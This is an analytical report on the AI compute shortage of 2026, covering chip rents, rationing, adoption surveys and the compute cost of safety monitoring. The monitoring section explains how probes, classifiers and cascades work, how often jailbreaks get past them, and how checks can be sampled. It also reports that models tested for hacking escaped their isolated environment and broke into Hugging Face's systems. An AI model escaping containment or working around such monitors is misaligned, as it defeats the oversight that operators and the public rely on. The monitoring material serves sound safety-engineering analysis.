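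Buyers also book more capacity than they need when they fear a shortage, which makes the shortage worse for everyone else. SemiAnalysis found that AI developers were renewing leases on old chips, which kept those chips from reaching smaller customers. If the fear passes, companies may give up little-used capacity, and a sold-out market can then have plenty available without any new chips.

### The price cuts of November 2026

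On 24 November, SemiAnalysis told clients it saw signs of a broader fall in chip rents. According to *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200* (2026), a report in the Taiwanese national newspaper 自由時報, SpaceX had cut its rents for small Blackwell clusters by up to 35%, and Anthropic would not renew its lease on about 50,000 H200 chips.

Parekh reports that the rent for small clusters fell from $15 or more per chip per hour to between $10 and $12, about what SpaceX's largest customers already paid. SpaceX was offering the H200s to new customers from early 2027 at about $5, when the going rate was $6.53. Ornn's index had also fallen from its recent peaks, by 16% for the H200 and by 24% for the newer B300.

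The cut in rents is fairly well established, because SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, confirmed the general pattern. He said that deployments of roughly 5,000 chips or fewer were getting cheaper, while some tightly connected clusters were getting more expensive (EconoTimes, *Musk Says SpaceX's Average GPU Rental Price Rises*, 2026).

The lease is more doubtful, since the reports all originate with SemiAnalysis. IT之家's *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商* (2026) reports that an Anthropic executive told analysts earlier in November that the SpaceX agreement would not continue beyond the middle of 2027. Musk replied that Anthropic had told him it would very probably keep renting, and on a much larger scale. Both companies have reasons to slant their accounts, because Anthropic wants good terms and SpaceX got nearly a third of its third-quarter revenue from Anthropic.

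Even if the report is right, Anthropic was not cutting its compute overall. From December it was due to pay SpaceX $3.1 billion a month, once SpaceX had delivered everything in the contract. At $5 an hour each, 50,000 chips would cost about $180 million for a full month, or 6% of that payment. More likely, Anthropic was giving up older chips on expensive short leases as newer ones arrived. Short-term compute had already reduced its third-quarter margin, and its agreement with Amazon included nearly a gigawatt of new capacity by the end of 2026.

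Rents were also still very high. At $9.07, a B200 cost 83% more to rent than in late April, when complaints of a shortage were widespread. The H200's rent had roughly doubled over the same period, from about $3.15. So November looks like the end of a spike, and it is too early to call it a glut.

A real surplus could follow in 2027. JPMorgan estimated that shipments of AI chips would grow from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027, according to The Information, which Parekh quotes. SemiAnalysis also expected new American rules on Chinese companies' remote use of chips in Southeast Asia to make more chips available in the United States. In April, however, SemiAnalysis still expected rents to keep rising, and they rose for another six months, so a few weeks of falling prices are weak evidence of a surplus.

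### How a glut and a shortage can coexist

Musk's description of prices moving in opposite directions is plausible, because AI chips are not interchangeable. In late November a B300 cost about 1.7 times as much per hour as an H200, but for running agents it is worth much more than that. Epoch AI's index implies that a B300 in a group of eight has about 13 times the agent capacity of an H100. The H200 has more memory than the H100, but that probably doesn't close most of the gap.

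A company that serves large models to agents may therefore give up its H200s even while it urgently needs newer chips. Older chips remain useful for other work, and SemiAnalysis notes that H100s can still be the best value for training. Rents for older chips depend on demand for such work, which can fall even as demand for agents rises.

How the chips are connected matters too. A developer that needs 50,000 linked chips for a training run can't assemble them from ten separate sets of 5,000. When many small sets come onto the market at once, their rents fall, but that developer is no better off. A company that serves a small open-weight model, though, can use almost any of these sets.

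Contract length also divides the market. A chip that is free for three months is no use to a bank that needs guaranteed service for three years. Large developers sign leases of four or five years, partly because new data centres take so long to build, and those leases can cover chips that don't exist yet. AWS can be sold out for 2027 while a provider with short leases, such as SpaceX, cuts prices to rent out its chips for next month.

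Buyers may also be unable to use spare chips because of where the chips are. Anthropic says that its customers in finance, healthcare and government increasingly need computing in their own region to meet legal requirements. A hospital whose patient records have to stay in Europe can't use idle chips in Tennessee to process them.

A claim of shortage or glut therefore needs to specify the chip, the cluster size, the contract length and sometimes the country. For the middle version, the best measure would be whether customers can buy tokens from a particular model at its posted price and normal speed. Chip rents and order books are less direct measures, and a change in either can take months to affect users.

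### Who goes without

When capacity is short, providers have several ways to decide who gets it, and different users lose under each:

| Method | Example | Who loses most |
|---|---|---|
| Price | CoreWeave's 20% increase | People with small budgets, however useful their work |
| Quota | Anthropic's weekly cap | Heavy users, including people who run agents all day |
| Queue | GitHub's pause in sign-ups | Newcomers and anyone in a hurry |
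| Time of day | Anthropic's peak-hour limits | People who must work at the busiest hours |
| Smaller default model | Copilot after the weekly limit | People with difficult tasks |
| Long contracts | CoreWeave's three-year minimum | Start-ups that can't predict their needs |
| Favoured customers | Anthropic's early release to about forty organisations | Everyone else, whatever they would pay |

Raising the price is the only method that both discourages use that buyers value less and brings in money for more chips. But willingness to pay doesn't reliably reflect social value. A charity's translation work may matter more than a trading firm's tenth analysis of the same report. Quotas protect a basic amount of use for everyone, but they also block some work that is worth far more than what light users do.

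In practice, providers combine quotas with pricing. Anthropic's peak-hour limits affected subscribers to its cheaper Pro plan most, and only about 2% of those on its most expensive plan. Windsurf, a coding tool, introduced daily and weekly quotas in March 2026 and sold extra capacity at API prices. Under such plans, quotas mostly limit people who can't or won't pay more.

Limits by time of day waste the least capacity, because they move flexible work into hours when chips would otherwise be idle. They also favour some countries. Anthropic's peak hours ran from noon to 6 p.m. GMT, which is 9 p.m. to 3 a.m. in Tokyo. Office workers in Japan would hardly have noticed them, while those in America or Europe would have found them harder to avoid.

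A shortage is hardest to detect when providers switch users to smaller models. Copilot subscribers who reached the weekly limit, for example, could continue if they let the software choose the model. Users get no error message, and for routine work the answers may be just as good. A study that counted only refusals would miss the move to cheaper models that Epoch AI expects in a shortage.

Long contracts move the risk from the provider to the customer. SemiAnalysis reports that smaller developers were agreeing to lease for more than four years and pay over 20% in advance, which had been unusual. A well-funded developer can do this, but a start-up that guesses wrong about its needs may go bankrupt. The chips also stay with whoever signed first, unless that customer sublets them to someone with a better use.

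Providers sometimes choose customers for reasons other than capacity. Tunguz attributes Anthropic's decision to limit its newest model to about forty organisations to both capacity and security, and more chips would remove only the first reason. Companies that depend on another firm's model are especially vulnerable to such choices. When Google capped Meta's use of Gemini, Meta could fall back on its own chips and model. A smaller social network that relied on Gemini to find scams would have had to buy from another provider, use a weaker model or check fewer posts.

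## Testing whether capacity is what holds adoption back

The rationing of 2026 shows that some customers wanted more AI than providers could sell them. The strong version of the bottleneck claim, that a lack of chips limits the spread of AI more than anything else does, goes much further. One way to test it is to imagine that the world's serving capacity doubled tomorrow while prices stayed the same, and ask how much more AI people would use, who would use it, and for what.

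At unchanged prices, the extra chips would help only the customers whom providers now limit or turn away, because everyone else already buys as much as they want. If unmet demand equaled 10% of current use, use would rise by 10% and the rest of the new chips would sit idle until providers cut prices. The increase in use therefore depends first on the size of unmet demand, and then on how people respond to lower prices.

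Nobody can run this experiment, but several kinds of evidence bear on it:

| Evidence | Result that would support the strong version | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Lifted quotas | Use jumps, including among new users | A new model or price often arrives at the same time |
| Waiting lists | Most people in the queue become steady customers | People join several queues, or join and never buy |
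| Price cuts | A small cut brings a large rise in total use | Customers may only be switching from another seller |
| Firms' plans | Firms that planned to adopt AI fail to do so | One small use is enough to count as adoption |
| Surveys of non-users | Many blame price, limits or refusals | People may not know what they would do with a better tool |

Anthropic came close to running the first of these tests when it removed its peak-hour limits in May 2026. Only Anthropic has the data to compare subscribers who had been hitting the limits with those who hadn't, and see whether the first group did more work overall or just moved it back into office hours. An Anthropic employee estimated that the limits would affect about 7% of users, which suggests that they held back few people, although those people probably used a large share of the tokens.

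### How use responds to price

Economists measure this response as an elasticity, the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) estimates it from OpenRouter data on open-weight models. Several companies sell the same model at different prices, so one seller's price can change while the model stays the same. A 1% lower price was associated with about 1.11% more tokens for that seller. Some of those tokens came from rival sellers, and OpenRouter's software sends requests to cheaper sellers, so total use must respond less.

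Lisk (2026) also used OpenRouter data and estimated an average elasticity of 0.78 or 1.10, depending on the assumed size of the potential market. Having to assume that size is awkward, because the thought experiment is meant in large part to show how many potential customers buy nothing.

If the elasticity is constant, the price at which providers could sell twice as many tokens is:

new price ÷ old price = 2^(−1 ÷ elasticity)

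If providers doubled their stock of chips, they would have to cut token prices by 47% to use all of it, given an estimated price elasticity of demand of 1.1. The cut would be 59% with an elasticity of 0.78 and 75% with 0.5. Providers could avoid such large cuts only if many customers were already waiting to buy at the old price.

The estimates of Demirer and colleagues are limited because their data end in December 2025, before the worst of the shortage, and measure responses over days. Firms can take months to decide what to do with AI, so the researchers leave open the possibility that years of falling prices raise use far more. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, also finds that overall demand responds weakly to price. But it finds that hobbyists and developers choose cheap models in large numbers, and that some very cheap models seem to have raised total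 use. However, OpenRouter handles just under 1% of the inference market, according to Nagle and Yue (2025).

Customers' purchases are informative too. Nagle and Yue found that closed models, which only their developers and chosen partners can serve, accounted for about 80% of tokens even though they cost roughly six times as much as open ones. Customers who mainly lacked affordable tokens would presumably have bought more of the cheaper ones. Demirer and colleagues found that at least 90% of tokens came from models well below the top of the range, so most customers weren't insisting on the best model either.

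### Why firms and people don't use AI

OpenRouter's customers have already adopted AI, so their behaviour reveals little about people who haven't. Official surveys provide the best evidence about that group. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers from about 117,000 American businesses, collected by the Census Bureau between November 2025 and February 2026. About 18% used AI. Weighted by number of employees, the figure is 32%, because large firms use AI more. Of the firms that used AI, 57% used it in three or fewer business functions, such as marketing or IT. Only about 10% of the firms the Bureau approached responded, and they may not be typical.

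The Bureau also asks firms about their plans, which allows a fairly direct test. TechInformed reports on a working paper by the US Bureau of Economic Analysis that compared these plans with what happened six months later. In the last quarter of 2025, over 20% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and in the second quarter of 2026 just over 21% were. On-demand chips were sold out for much of that time. If a lack of capacity had kept many firms from adopting AI, adoption should have fallen short of their plans, as it did in 2023. Because these figures are totals, some firms that planned to adopt AI may not have done so, while others may have adopted it without planning to. Even so, the totals are hard to reconcile with the strong version of the claim.

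Firms that don't use AI rarely cite obstacles that more chips would remove. Smith reports in *Data Show Limited AI Adoption Among North Carolina Businesses* that among the state's firms with no plans to use AI, the leading obstacle was lack of relevance, not cost. In the European Union, about 20% of firms with ten or more employees used AI in 2025. *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, by the AI Council at BCCI, presents figures from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. Of the firms that had considered AI but didn't use it, 70% lacked expertise, 54% were unsure of the legal consequences and 53% worried about data protection.

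The 70% figure covers only firms that had considered using AI but didn't use it, and these make up 11.1% of all European firms. The share of all firms that gave this reason was therefore 7.76%, though people often quote the 70% as if it described all of them. Most firms without AI had never considered using it, and Eurostat didn't ask them why.

Eurostat doesn't list a shortage of capacity among the possible reasons for not using AI, so a shortage could show up only as high cost. Euronews (2026) reports that 5.67% of firms with 50 to 249 employees gave cost-related reasons, about half as many as lacked expertise. If every firm that cited cost had adopted AI, the share of firms that size using it would have risen from about 30% to 36%. This is a rough upper limit on what cheaper AI could have done for the firms that Eurostat asked. It overstates the effect of cheaper tokens, because the cost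 of AI also includes software, consultants and training. However, some firms that never considered AI may have assumed that it was too expensive, and the survey predates the shortage of 2026.

Differences in adoption within Europe are also too large for capacity to explain. European firms buy AI almost entirely from American cloud companies, according to The Next Web's *Why EU business AI adoption is rising and still not catching up*, so a firm in Bucharest can rent much the same models at much the same prices as one in Copenhagen. Yet 42% of Danish firms used AI in 2025, compared with 5% of Romanian firms. The same price is harder to afford in a poorer country, so cost may explain part of the gap, but firms in both countries have access to nearly the same chips.

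Many chatbots are free for individuals, and most people who don't use them feel no need to. Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* (2026) reports that 33% of people aged 16 to 74 had used generative AI in the previous three months. When non-users were asked for their main reason, 64% said they felt no need for it, 14% said they weren't sure how to use it and 9% said they hadn't heard of it.

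### Use grew quickly during the shortage

If capacity limited the number of users, adoption should have slowed in 2026. Instead, the share of American adults who used AI on at least six days a week rose from 8% in March to 19% in August, a period that included some of the tightest rationing. Edelman reports these figures in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled*, using polls by Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos.

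The level of AI use is uncertain. Pew Research Center (2026) found in February that 24% of adults used chatbots daily, three times Epoch AI's figure for March, and that 51% didn't use them at all. Small differences in question wording probably matter a great deal, and Epoch AI changed several of its questions in October, so its newest poll isn't fully comparable with the earlier ones. The upward trend is more reliable than either figure. More chips might have made use grow faster still, but near-daily use more than doubled within half a year, so capacity can't be a very tight limit on how many people use AI.

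### Organisations as the limit

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the best-known argument that something other than capacity limits adoption. It distinguishes between the invention of new AI methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption and diffusion of those products. Progress can be very fast at one stage and slow at the next. A new model may be available to millions of people within a day, but a hospital still has to decide which tasks to give it, connect it to patient records, train staff and work out who is responsible for mistakes.

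Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is electricity. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little at first. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and reorganized the building, the work and the workforce around the flow of production. This reorganization took about forty years, and generating more electricity would not have done it for them. Narayanan and Kapoor also note that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but that it was used for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

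The surveys fit this account fairly well. Firms say they lack skills and legal certainty, and most adopters use AI for only a few functions. In a survey of 23,717 American employees in February 2026, half used AI at work but only 13% did so daily, according to Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026).

The comparison with electricity may overstate the delay. An agent can often work with a firm's existing software and files, much as a new employee would, so some gains don't have to wait for a redesign. Capacity and organisational change can also affect each other. A manager deciding whether to rebuild a department around agents needs to know whether they will be available at busy times and at a predictable price. Sudden quotas and outages are a good reason to wait. In a survey, that manager might well cite risk or a lack of expertise, and the survey would not record the chip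 shortage as a cause.

### A few heavy users can absorb the chips

The best objection to all this evidence concerns agents. Adoption surveys count users, so a firm that writes one advertisement a week with a chatbot counts the same as one that runs a thousand agents. But demand for chips depends on the number of tokens used, and a small group of users can account for most of them.

Suppose a company has 950 employees who each use 10,000 tokens a day and 50 programmers whose agents each use a million. The programmers are 5% of the users but consume 84% of the tokens. If the company's quota doubled, the programmers could use up the entire increase by consuming a little over twice as many tokens as before, and a survey of how many employees use AI would show no change.

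The same could happen worldwide. Li and Bye's low estimate is that the chips shipped through 2027 could run 30 million agents, about one for each software engineer in the world. If each engineer kept one agent running day and night, they would use all that capacity without any new profession or industry adopting AI.

So the strong version is much more plausible for how intensively people use AI than for how many people use it. Google's cap on Meta fits this, since Meta had money, skilled staff and working projects but still had to cut back. Heavy users also face other limits, though. Someone has to decide what the agents should do and check the results, and a programmer who can review ten changes a day gains little from an agent that writes a hundred. Automated checking can loosen that limit, but it uses more tokens.

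The effect of extra capacity also depends on what it is used for. If capacity doubled at today's prices, people who already run coding agents would probably benefit first, because the quotas of 2026 mainly restricted them. The increase would not affect a dental practice that has never considered AI.

### Which customers go without

A shortage affects three groups of customers differently. Large customers with contracts lose the most tokens when a provider limits their usage, but they can usually negotiate, pay another supplier or reserve chips years ahead.

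Small developers who buy on demand have no reserved capacity, so their options in a shortage depend on whether they use an open-weight or a closed model. Demirer and colleagues counted 90 companies serving models at the end of 2025, up from 27 at the start of the year, and more than 20 of them offered some of the same open-weight models. A developer who faces a queue at one of these companies can switch to another. Nearly all sellers of a given closed model charge the same price, which typically doesn't change while the model is on sale. The price therefore doesn't rise to reduce demand when demand exceeds supply, and developers run into usage limits or error messages.

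Firms can switch to another model, but many would have to do it under pressure. In data from Microsoft's Azure cloud, Demirer and colleagues found that more than half of firms used only one model in a given month. Most of the others did over 90% of their work with a single model.

Providers can move free users to a smaller model most easily, because free users have no contract. How much these users lose depends on what they ask. Paying customers on OpenRouter choose much weaker models for translation than for programming, which suggests that a smaller model is good enough for simple tasks. But a student with a hard physics problem may get a wrong answer and have no way of knowing that a better model would have got it right.

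### Where the chips are

Access is also unequal between countries. Bogaart and colleagues, citing Epoch AI's AI Chip Imports data, report that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, which leaves 18% for everyone else. Per person, the United States has received about 30 times as much as China and about 75 times as much as the rest of the world.

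The estimates combine customs records with data on domestic production (Epoch AI, *Geopolitics of AI*), so they include chips that China makes for itself. Smuggled or re-exported chips may appear under the wrong country, but a different method gives similar results. Epoch AI counted large clusters of AI chips in May 2025 and found about three quarters of their computing power in the United States and 15% in China, with only marginal shares in Germany, Japan and France.

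Many countries have almost no inference capacity. The Oxford researchers Zoe Hawkins, Vili Lehdonvirta and Boxi Wu mapped where the big public cloud companies host AI chips and found them in only about thirty countries. Some of those countries had chips suited to training large models, while others had only older chips more useful for inference. A university in most of Africa or Latin America therefore has to send its requests abroad or buy its own hardware.

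None of this measures who uses the chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that customers rent many clusters remotely, so a chip in Texas may be serving a user in Nairobi. Microsoft's AI diffusion report for the second half of 2025 put the share of working-age people using generative AI at 64% in the United Arab Emirates, 61% in Singapore and 28% in the United States. Having most of the world's chips evidently doesn't give a country the highest rate of use, since Singapore's rate was more than twice the American one with a tiny fraction of the chips.

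Poorer countries use AI much less. In September 2025, the Anthropic Economic Index found that Singapore used Claude 4.6 times as much as expected from its working-age population, while India used it about a quarter as much as expected. Use rose with income per person, but income is correlated with education, internet access, office work and the ability to pay in dollars, so the pattern alone can't show how much a lack of local chips contributes to the gap.

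### Why free models still need chips

Countries and firms that providers neglect can download an open-weight model, but the download contains only the parameters. To answer requests, someone still needs electricity, software to distribute the work, and chips with enough memory to hold the parameters.

The smallest practical H100 server for Kimi K2.6 has eight chips. Renting it at the March 2026 price of $2.35 per chip per hour costs about $165,000 a year, whether it has one user or hundreds. A ministry with a few dozen users can't fill the large batches that make serving cheap, so it pays far more per token than a big provider does, even though the model was free.

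Smaller models need much less computing capacity, and some run on an ordinary laptop. These may be all that a school needs for translation or simple explanations. Open weights also benefit users, because nobody can withdraw the model and competition between hosts keeps its price down. Users then depend on chips, which more companies can supply, rather than on one company's model.

### When a foreign data centre is good enough

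For most requests, distance hardly matters. Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so a round trip to a data centre 10,000 kilometres away takes about 0.1 seconds, or somewhat more on real routes. A user who waits several seconds for an answer won't notice the delay. An agent that makes 50 requests one after another loses about five seconds. Norway, for example, hosts very little of the world's AI compute, yet 56% of its people had used generative AI, according to the 2025 survey.

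Foreign capacity is a poor substitute for local capacity when the law requires data to stay in the country, when internet connections are slow or often fail, or when a delay of a tenth of a second matters, as in live speech. Customers may also be unable to pay in a foreign currency, or the provider may not sell in their country.

Political risk is harder to judge. A foreign government or company can cut off access, and a customer abroad may have little power to object. A country that uses AI to draft letters can accept that risk, but one that runs its hospitals or tax system on AI may want some chips at home, even at a higher cost per token. To protect itself against a cutoff, it needs only enough local chips to run the services it can't do without.

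## Costing safety monitoring and setting its level when capacity is short

Providers use some of their serving capacity for monitoring, which means checking what people ask of a model and what the model writes or does in response. Most monitors are AI models that run on the same kinds of chips as the models they check. When chips are short, monitoring takes up chips that could serve waiting customers, so the provider has to decide how much checking is worth that loss. The loss depends heavily on the monitor's design. Some published designs add about 1% to the compute needed to serve a request, while others add more than 20%.

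### What each kind of monitor costs

The most thorough approach is to have a second large model read every exchange. The worked example of the GB200 rack gives a rough estimate of the compute this takes. Each request there took about 1 millisecond of arithmetic for 8,000 input tokens and up to 0.5 milliseconds for 1,000 output tokens. A monitor of the same size would take a little over 1.1 milliseconds to read all 9,000 tokens. If it then gave a one-word verdict, monitoring would add about 75% to the arithmetic time per request. If it wrote 1,000 tokens of reasoning first, monitoring would add about 110%.

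This kind of monitoring can use much more inference capacity when it covers agents. A provider normally saves the agent's KV cache between steps, but a different model can't use that cache and has to process the text itself. In the earlier example of an agent that works for 50 steps, a monitor that reads the transcript once, at the end, processes 100,000 tokens, while one that rereads everything after each step processes about 2.5 million. The second monitor could avoid this by keeping its own cache, but that takes up memory that could hold another customer's session.

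A classifier, a smaller model trained only to recognise harmful exchanges, needs less compute, roughly in proportion to its size. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that Google's open model Gemma 3 4B, with 4 billion parameters, needs about 8 billion operations per token. At the same rate of two operations per parameter, the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 54 billion, so using the small model to check the large one would add about 15% to the large model's compute.

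A probe needs far less compute because it reads the served model's internal activity instead of its text. As a model processes a token, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds them up to get a score for how likely the exchange is to be harmful. The served model computes the activations anyway, so *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), which tested probes on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, counts them as adding no compute. A probe that reads every layer of the larger Gemma model takes about 377,000 operations per token, according to Cunningham and colleagues. That is less than a hundred-thousandth of what the model itself needs.

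A probe works only with the model that produced its training data, and only someone with access to that model's activations can run it. A company that buys tokens from a closed model sees only text, so it has to use a classifier or a second model for its own checks.

A cascade screens every exchange with a monitor that uses little compute and passes only the suspicious ones to a monitor that uses more. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to a 2001 system for finding objects in images, in which a quick test rejected most candidates and left the hard cases for slower tests. The first monitor can be allowed many false alarms, because a flagged exchange goes to the second monitor and the user doesn't see a refusal.

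### The overhead formula

For a cascade of two checks, the monitoring overhead is:

k = k1 + e × k2

Here k1 is the compute used by the smaller first check and k2 the compute used by the larger second check, both as fractions of the compute that serves the request. The first check escalates a share e of exchanges to the second. If k1 is 0.5%, e is 5% and k2 is 50%, monitoring uses k = 0.5% + 0.05 × 50% = 3% of the serving compute.

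The provider needs 1 + k units of compute for every unit that serves a request. Monitoring therefore takes k ÷ (1 + k) of the total, or 2.9% in this example. If the chips were already full, the number of requests served must fall by the same percentage.

Changing one number at a time shows which of them matter:

| Design | Overhead |
|---|---|
| The example above | 3% |
| The cheap check escalates 20% of exchanges | 10.5% |
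| The expensive check costs 110% | 6% |
| The cheap check is a classifier costing 15% | 17.5% |

Anthropic's results match the formula well. Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade whose first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic to it. If running the second classifier on all traffic takes 1 unit of compute, the cascade takes 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units. The first classifier accounts for 77% of that, the same share they report. They then replaced the first classifier with a probe that uses almost no compute and escalated about 5.5% of traffic. This should cut compute from 0.43 to 0.055 units, or nearly eightfold, and they report a reduction of roughly eightfold.

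The formula can mislead if e is measured in exchanges instead of compute. Suspicious exchanges may be longer than average, particularly when they come from agents. If the 5% of sessions that a probe escalates contain 20% of the tokens, the overhead will be about 10.5% instead of 3%. The escalated share can also change from day to day. After news of a chemical attack, for instance, many people may ask innocent questions that resemble dangerous ones. A provider that has reserved chips for an average day then has to delay the escalated checks or use chips meant for customers.

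A longer cascade adds a term for each further check:

k = k1 + e1 × k2 + e1 × e2 × k3 + …

Developers need these further checks because dangerous exchanges are rare. Suppose one exchange in 100,000 is dangerous and a monitor flags 0.05% of all exchanges. It flags 50 of the 100,000, and at least 49 are false alarms. A provider with 10 million exchanges a day would have 5,000 flags to review daily. At five minutes each, that would take more than 50 people working full time.

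OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) accordingly describes four successive automated layers before any human response: activation probes, a model that reviews the activity, an agent that investigates it, and a further automated investigation. An investigating agent can use far more compute than the session it examines. If the review model in the 3% example sent 2% of its cases to the agent, and each investigation used 20 times as much compute as the original session, the investigations would cover only one session in a thousand but add another 2 percentage points.

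### Anthropic's classifiers became much cheaper

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's first version of this defence. Anthropic wrote a list of allowed and forbidden content, called a constitution, used models to generate examples from it, and trained one classifier to check prompts and another to check replies. *Exstill* (2026), which collects published figures on monitoring, reports that the classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards) from 86% to 4.4%. It also reports that inference took 23.7% more compute and that the share of real traffic refused rose by 0.38 percentage points.

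With a 23.7% overhead, the same chips can serve about 81% (1 ÷ 1.237) of the requests they could serve without the classifiers, so the provider loses about 19% of its capacity.

Cunningham and colleagues compared this design with three later ones. They paid people to search for jailbreaks and counted a jailbreak as serious if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The paper gives each system's compute relative to the older design. The overheads below assume that the older design still cost 23.7%:

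| System | Approximate overhead | Serious jailbreaks per million attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and replies | 24% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One larger classifier reading the whole exchange | 36% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 6.6% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 0.8% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The last row is close to Anthropic's estimate for the successor, which *Exstill* gives as roughly 1% of compute on traffic to Claude Opus 4.0. Moving from the large single classifier to the cascade of two classifiers cut the compute used for monitoring 5.4-fold, but only part of that reduction came from the cascade, since a newer, more efficient classifier alone would have cut it threefold.

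The evidence that the cheapest system is also the safest is weaker than the table suggests, because testers found so few serious jailbreaks. They found 13 in 695,000 attempts against the oldest design and one in 198,000 against the newest. If the newest design were no better than the oldest, they would have expected to find between three and four, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The questions and payment rules also differed for some of the systems. The newest system is probably no worse than the oldest, at about a thirtieth of the cost.

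All four systems look for a narrow set of weapons-related harms. A monitor that also had to recognise fraud, hacking and misbehaving agents might escalate many more exchanges, so 1% is a poor estimate of the compute that monitoring in general requires.

### OpenAI's and Google's figures use other denominators

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes Safety Reasoner, an internal model that reads a written policy and reasons about whether content breaks it. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, small classifiers select which content Safety Reasoner reviews. It checks images and video step by step as the product generates them. OpenAI reports that safety reasoning took as much as 16% of total compute in some recent launches. That figure is a peak, because OpenAI often starts a launch with strict policies and heavy checking and then adjusts them as it learns more about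 the risks.

The 16% is a share of the total, while Anthropic's 23.7% is an addition to the compute that serves the request. A share of 16% corresponds to an overhead of 0.16 ÷ 0.84, or 19%, so the gap between the two figures is about 5 percentage points rather than 8.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead of monitoring agents at roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, though this varies a lot between kinds of work. OpenAI expanded this monitoring after models it was testing for hacking skills escaped from their isolated environment in July 2026 and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. Probes run on every token, and increasingly compute-intensive automated investigators examine whatever the probes flag, including the model's reasoning and tool use.

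Probes use so little compute that nearly all of this 20% must come from the later checks. If reviewing a session took as much compute as the session itself, the reviewer would have to read one session in five to reach that figure. OpenAI may escalate fewer sessions but investigate each at greater length.

| Monitoring | Published figure | Extra compute per request | Fewer requests on full chips |
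|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first classifiers | 23.7% of serving compute | 23.7% | 19% |
| Anthropic's successor | about 1% of compute | about 1% | about 1% |
| OpenAI's Safety Reasoner, highest | 16% of total compute | 19% | 16% |
| OpenAI's monitoring of agents | about 20% of monitored inference | about 20% | about 17% |

The last row needs particular care because OpenAI gave its estimate for training and evaluation. In reinforcement learning, the inference used to write the attempts takes only 25% to 57% of a run's operations by the earlier estimate, depending on how many attempts the developer keeps. Monitoring that adds 20% to the inference would then add only 5% to 11% to the whole run. According to *Exstill*, OpenAI has also extended this monitoring to all of its customers' tool-using work with the model Astra, which OpenAI says takes significant compute. Nearly all of the compute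 for those customers' requests is inference, so the overhead could be close to the full 20%.

Google's figure uses yet another denominator, the cost of running Gemini 2.5 Flash alone as the monitor. *Exstill* reports that a probe on Gemini, Google's main model, passes about 8% of traffic to Flash, a smaller model, and is more accurate than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. Converting this into an overhead requires knowing what Flash costs relative to the model it checks. The two numbers are also hard to reconcile. Sending 8% of traffic to Flash should cost at least 8%, or about a twelfth, of running Flash on everything, unless the escalated exchanges are much shorter than average. The fiftieth may come from a different setting or test set.

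### Why the same overhead costs more in a shortage

A provider with idle chips can run monitors on them for little more than the price of the electricity. When customers are waiting for every chip, monitoring also costs the provider the money those customers would have paid. Suppose a provider's chips would bring in $300 million a month if they were fully loaded and ran no monitoring. A monitoring overhead of 20% would cut the number of requests by a sixth and revenue by $50 million, while an overhead of 1% would cost about $3 million. In a month with enough idle chips to run the monitors, neither overhead would reduce revenue.

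Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that OpenAI has said it won't bill customers for this overhead. Customers may still bear part of the burden if OpenAI's chips are fully in use, because monitoring leaves less capacity for them and OpenAI may have to tighten its usage limits.

A rough calculation shows how a shortage changes the decision. Suppose each request takes 1 cent of chip time to serve, customers pay 3 cents per request, and an extra check would need half as much compute as the request. Suppose also that one request in 50 million would cause $1 million of damage and that the check would prevent half of those cases. The expected benefit of the check is then $1 million × 0.5 ÷ 50 million, or 1 cent per request.

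The check costs half a cent and is worth doing if the provider can get more chips at the normal price. If it can't, the check uses capacity that could have served half of a 3-cent request, so it costs 1.5 cents and no longer seems worthwhile. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real probability of a disaster to within a factor of ten. But a provider that has never estimated the benefit will probably notice only the higher cost, and will be tempted to cut the check.

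The provider would pay for only part of the damage, so its interest differs from society's. If it expected lawsuits and lost customers to cost it a tenth of the $1 million, the check would be worth a tenth of a cent to it, and it would skip the check even if it had spare chips.

A shortage can also reduce safety work outside the company that runs short, as it did when Google's cap affected Meta's content moderation. Outside investigators face the same problem. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, investigated the Hugging Face incident by having AI models read about 1,300 agent transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR repeatedly had to ask OpenAI for a higher usage limit, which rose from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute, and that METR spent roughly $400,000 on tokens. At the final limit, METR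 could have used tokens at more than a quarter of the average combined rate of Meta's 85,000 employees. In a severe shortage, OpenAI might have had to choose between giving that capacity to METR and giving it to customers.

### Sampling and delayed checks

A provider can save compute by sending only a random sample of exchanges to the expensive check. Sampling is good at finding behaviour that happens often. If the provider checks a share s of sessions and the monitor recognises a bad session with probability d, then its chance of catching at least one of n bad sessions is:

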